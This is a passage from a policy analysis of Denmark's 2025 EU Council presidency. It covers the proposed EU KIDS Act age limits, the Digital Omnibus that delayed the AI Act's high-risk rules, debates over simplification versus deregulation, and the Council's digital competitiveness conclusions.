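- Spain and Sweden wanted countries to be free to set a higher age than the EU's.
- Austria feared that mini accounts would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands that children with less parental support would lose out.
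- Finland was still working out its position, and six other countries did not say whether they supported a minimum age.

Luxembourg supports the law but dislikes an important part of it. Its minister, Elisabeth Margue, called for swift adoption, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026). But Luxembourg also found the mini accounts "complex and impractical", according to Stroebele Romero.

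Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, has since drafted the first changes for the Council. Meineck reports that the draft would block anyone who has not proved they are over 18 from social media and video platforms for at least eight hours a night. It would also require chatbot providers to keep records of signs of serious danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and send early warnings to parents. Meineck objects that this could harm children whose parents are the source of the danger. The hardest negotiations are still to come, because the draft barely changes the age limit or the mini accounts.

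The Parliament is likely to want a strict law. In November 2025 it called for a minimum age of 16 across the EU, with access from 13 if parents agree. That resolution was not binding, and the Parliament now has to settle its position on the Commission's text.

### How much of the proposal came from Denmark

Other politicians had started pushing for a minimum age before Denmark's presidency began. The European think tank interface points out that President Emmanuel Macron announced in June 2025 that he wanted to ban social media for under-15s in France, just over two weeks before Stage Olsen and her colleagues published their joint article. Stieffatre describes France as the presidency's main supporter on the issue. Von der Leyen announced the expert panel a month before the Horsens meeting. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* cites the panel's report, consultations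 and new research on children's experiences as evidence for the Commission's proposal, but not the Jutland Declaration.

Even so, the presidency probably made the proposal easier to put forward. The Horsens debate was an early sign to the Commission that most governments would accept a binding age limit. The limit of 15 also matches what Denmark and France wanted, whereas the panel's main recommendation concerned children under 13 and the Parliament had asked for 16. This is at most weak evidence of the presidency's influence, since 15 is also the obvious compromise between 14 and 16.

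National plans for age limits, including Denmark's, may have mattered more than the declaration. The Commission justifies a single age partly by the need to replace diverging national rules that obstruct the EU's single market. That argument became stronger as more governments prepared their own limits, and it also helps answer the doubts about a legal basis that some governments had raised at Horsens. Denmark's limit of 15 therefore helped make the case for a European law, although Denmark now opposes the mini accounts in it.

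## Simpler digital rules and competitiveness in AI

Stage Olsen asked for new rules to protect minors, but she also wanted the EU to lighten its existing digital rules. EU politicians call this simplification. Strictly, simplification means achieving the same protection with less work, for example by letting a company report a cyberattack once instead of separately to several authorities. Deregulation removes or weakens the protection itself. A delay keeps the rule but postpones when companies must follow it, so people go without its protection until then.

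A Danish proposal shows how hard it can be to tell simplification from deregulation. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents", including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In its 2025 *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, written for the Commission, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs recommended removing these breaches from the definition. It argued that they were already punishable under other laws and that the extra reports would distract authorities from more serious cases. But authorities can punish only the breaches they know about, and mandatory reports are one way they find out, so the change would reduce paperwork but might also weaken protection.

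### "No sacred cows"

In July 2025, it was unclear whether the simplification package the Commission was preparing would include the AI Act and the DSA. Stage Olsen wanted the review to cover both. "There are no sacred cows here", she told Kroet in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*. She spoke of making the AI Act easier to interpret and reducing its reporting demands, but did not name any DSA duty she would cut.

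The US government and American technology companies were criticising the EU's AI rules at the time. Stage Olsen denied that this criticism was the reason for a review, saying that Europe had to simplify "for our own sake, not for others". She acknowledged an indirect connection, because Europe had to keep up with the United States. The two statements are compatible, because a government can worry about American competition without giving in to American pressure. But everyone operating in Europe has to follow the same rules, as she also pointed out, so American companies would benefit from lighter ones too.

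### Denmark's support for a pause

Earlier that month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, had asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act because they had too little time to comply. Denmark supported a narrower pause. Its ministry wanted to postpone only the high-risk rules, and only if their technical standards were not ready in time.

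The standards matter because the AI Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it must interpret the requirements itself, and an authority may later disagree. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview of the law's timetable last updated in October 2026.

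During the Horsens meeting in October 2025, Stage Olsen called a pause legitimate and welcome. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she said, according to Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. This is a good argument for postponing rules that depend on missing standards until those standards exist, but it does not justify a fixed two-year pause for the whole law.

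Other governments had made similar demands before Denmark took over the presidency. At the telecommunications ministers' meeting in June 2025, Poland's representative promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism, as Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reports. Czechia suggested a two-year delay for everything not yet in force, while Spain's minister wanted to synchronise the clocks rather than stop them, according to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. At the same meeting, Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act if the standards were late.

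The Commission had therefore publicly considered Denmark's argument before the presidency began. In September, one of its officials told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall" moratorium, according to *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). That still allowed a limited delay, which the Commission proposed two months later.

### The December meeting

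As Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish* explains, the Digital Omnibus consists of two proposals, one to amend the AI Act and one to amend other digital laws, including the GDPR. Both went to the General Affairs Council, where European affairs ministers usually meet. Marie Bjerre held that post in Denmark. Stage Olsen had called for the package, but she would not have chaired ministers' negotiations on it even if it had arrived earlier.

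Telecommunications ministers kept the Business Wallet and the Fitness Check, a Commission review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The presidency built one of the debates at their formal meeting on 5 December 2025 around this review. In its background note, the Council of the EU's *Simplification and digitalisation* (2025), it proposed two steps:

1. Simplify the rulebook by looking at the combined effect of the laws, at definitions that do not match and at the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers.
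2. Simplify implementation and enforcement through realistic deadlines, guidance and standards that are ready before the rules apply, and more consistent decisions by national authorities.

The second step applies the lesson of the AI Act to digital law in general. It could help companies without weakening any protection, because it mainly requires public authorities to do their work on time.

The note also cites the Commission's targets of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. These targets are a poor test of whether a change simplifies rules or deregulates, because removing a useful reporting requirement saves as much work as removing a pointless one.

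To show how slowly reform was moving, the presidency pointed out that the EU had fully implemented only 11.2% of Mario Draghi's recommendations. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had published a report on European competitiveness the year before. The percentage covers all his recommendations and does not count partly implemented ones, so it is a poor measure of progress on digital rules in particular.

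Schack Pedersen almost certainly chaired the meeting in Stage Olsen's place, since the Council of the EU quotes him as the presidency's minister. Her maternity leave had not yet begun, but the lunch debate was about cyberattacks, which fell under his portfolio.

In *Verslag Telecomraad*, the Dutch ministers Karremans and van Marum told their parliament that the debate let governments discuss burdens without pre-empting the omnibus negotiations. Several governments insisted that simplification must not become deregulation, and several asked the Commission to be sparing with new legislation. The Netherlands thought the proposed GDPR changes went beyond simplification, and it had serious concerns about a central European reporting point for cybersecurity incidents. In *EU digital simplification package needs to lead to clearer rules, ministers urge*, Tar (2025) reports further warnings, about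 new burdens and risks to national security.

### How the AI Act changed

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November, and the EU adopted it unusually quickly. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

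The main changes appear in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the adoption:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
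- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it.
- More companies may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, where this is strictly necessary.
- AI functions that only make a product more convenient or efficient do not count as safety components, which would make them high-risk.
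- The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission can add requirements for AI under the machinery rules instead.
- Since 2 December 2026, the law has banned AI systems intended to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

The new definition of a safety component is simplification in the strict sense if it only clarifies what the law was meant to cover. The weaker training duty is minor deregulation, and the ban on sexual deepfakes is new regulation. The delay is the most important change for most companies.

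The Commission had proposed dates that could vary with the availability of standards. The Netherlands argued in December for a fixed date, and the final law has fixed dates. Stage Olsen had argued for the delay because the standards were not ready. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the delay will now end even if standards are still missing. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If important ones are missing in late 2027, companies could use her argument to ask for another delay.

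### The objections and the reply

BEUC, the umbrella organisation for Europe's consumer groups, set out its requests to the incoming presidency in *Danish Presidency of the European Union* (2025). It saw some benefits for consumers in simplification, as long as laws kept their main objectives, but asked Denmark not to reopen the GDPR. Denmark had already given two commissioners a paper in April 2025 on making data protection rules easier to follow. Its digital ministry saw value in exempting companies below a threshold from having to tell people how they use their data or give them access to it.

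After the Commission published the omnibus, BEUC's *EU’s plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025) concluded that it would weaken privacy, delay AI rules and mainly benefit large technology companies from outside Europe. In December, BEUC wrote to the governments' ambassadors in Brussels that the proposals seemed to lead towards deregulation (*Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals*, 2025). BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later criticised the Commission for not assessing the impact of the AI proposal.

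In a letter, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the plans an attempt to "covertly dismantle" Europe's strongest digital protections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025).

The Commission told ministers in December that the core principles of EU digital law would remain in place. The adopted law's preamble also presents the changes as preserving the level of protection. The high-risk rules will require largely the same things once they apply, but the changes delay them, so someone whose job application is sorted by AI in early 2027 will not have protections that the original law would have provided.

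Bjerre responded to a different criticism, that the EU was giving in to President Trump. In *Danish presidency has bolstered Europe's defence and competitiveness, minister says*, Walker and Jones quote her as saying that "Europe needed better competitiveness, whether we had Trump or not". Like Stage Olsen's comments in July, her answer explains the Danish motive but does not show that the changes are harmless.

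BEUC's claim about who benefits is weak on the AI Act. European companies had asked for a longer pause than they got, and the omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, who include the largest American AI companies. BEUC's concern about future exemptions is better founded. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*, BEUC welcomes the continued coverage of toys and medical devices but points out that the Commission can later limit some of the AI Act's duties. The law allows this only where product rules offer equivalent protection, so the risk depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

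People who wanted more change have also criticised the amendments. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the delay has postponed the burden Stage Olsen complained about without reducing it much.

### Building European capability in AI

To make Europe more competitive, Denmark's programme aimed to strengthen its capability in AI, cloud computing and data, as well as to lighten rules. In its comments to the Commission, the Danish ministry said Europe was falling behind because it invested too little in AI and made too little use of it. The ministry supported AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for developing AI models, but warned that many smaller companies could not use such computing power without good data and practical help. It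 preferred to start by expanding uses of AI that had already worked.

The ministry called its approach to digital sovereignty "pragmatic". It wanted Europe to build up its own capacity without excluding trusted foreign suppliers or requiring companies to keep everything in Europe.

Ministers discussed digital sovereignty over lunch at Horsens. According to the Council of the EU, many wanted to focus on the most important areas, such as cloud computing, AI, semiconductors and cybersecurity. Nearly all mentioned public procurement as a tool, with a preference for trustworthy European products, although some were more cautious. Governments buy a lot of technology, so such a preference would give European suppliers customers without a new subsidy, but public bodies may pay more or get a worse product.

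On 5 December ministers unanimously adopted the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the Digital Decade* (2025), the document that Denmark had promised in its programme. The verbs in this non-binding text show how much ministers were prepared to promise:

| Subject | What the ministers agreed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | The Council "commits" to giving the Commission's proposals its full attention, with a view to swift results. | A commitment to work on the proposals, not to adopt them |
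| AI gigafactories | The text "reiterates" the commitment of the Commission and governments to develop them. | An existing commitment, with no new money, number or deadline |
| Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to spread AI in key sectors and public services | The Council "invites" the Commission and governments to carry it out. | Encouragement |
| Public procurement | The Council "invites" the Commission to consider its targeted use, "where appropriate", when it reviews the EU's digital targets. | Encouragement to consider an idea |
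| Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned law on data centres and cloud services | The Council "looks forward" to a proposal and calls for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. | Encouragement |

The passage on procurement is much weaker than the lunch debate. The weaker wording suited Denmark's position, as did the conclusions' repeated description of digital sovereignty as "open".

These documents contain little about risks from AI. The conclusions call for trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety, fundamental rights and intellectual property. At Horsens, ministers wanted an assessment of the risks to children. In the July interview, Stage Olsen discussed AI rules in terms of burdens and competitiveness. None of the documents address the possibility that very capable systems could help people build weapons or could escape human control. These risks were not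 part of the agenda, but their absence does not show what she thought about them.

### Fewer rules, except for minors

Stage Olsen wanted to review the DSA for unnecessary burdens, enforce it more firmly and add new rules for minors. A review and firmer enforcement are compatible, since a law is easier to enforce when its requirements are clear and do not overlap with others.

The December debate on enforcing the DSA showed where simplification becomes difficult. According to the Council of the EU, authorities in several countries had found child sexual abuse material, dangerous weapons and prescription-only drugs on online marketplaces. Some governments wanted stricter enforcement against companies from outside the EU. The Netherlands and others replied that stricter rules would also have to apply to European companies, adding to their burdens. Enforcing existing rules was less controversial.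 Agence Europe's *At Telecommunications Council, EU27 welcome sanction against X* reports that ministers widely welcomed the €120 million fine for the social network X, which the Commission had announced that morning.

New rules for minors are harder to reconcile with simplification, because age checks and safer design cost companies money and add work. The Jutland Declaration justifies such rules because protecting minors is an exceptional need. This position is coherent, since a government can want fewer rules in general and still make exceptions. Children have a better claim to one than most groups because they are less able to protect themselves.

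But the exception needs limits. The declaration's demands range from age verification to digital coins in games, and some are less urgent than others. Consumer groups could also argue that privacy is an exceptional need, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would support them. A real need also does not show that a particular rule works or is worth its cost. The December conclusions stress the importance of impact assessments for this purpose, without an exception for rules on minors.

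Stage Olsen could have made a better argument, which is that replacing differing national age limits with one clear European rule could protect children better and be easier for companies to follow. But this works only if the rule is simple, and the mini accounts in the EU KIDS Act are not simple.
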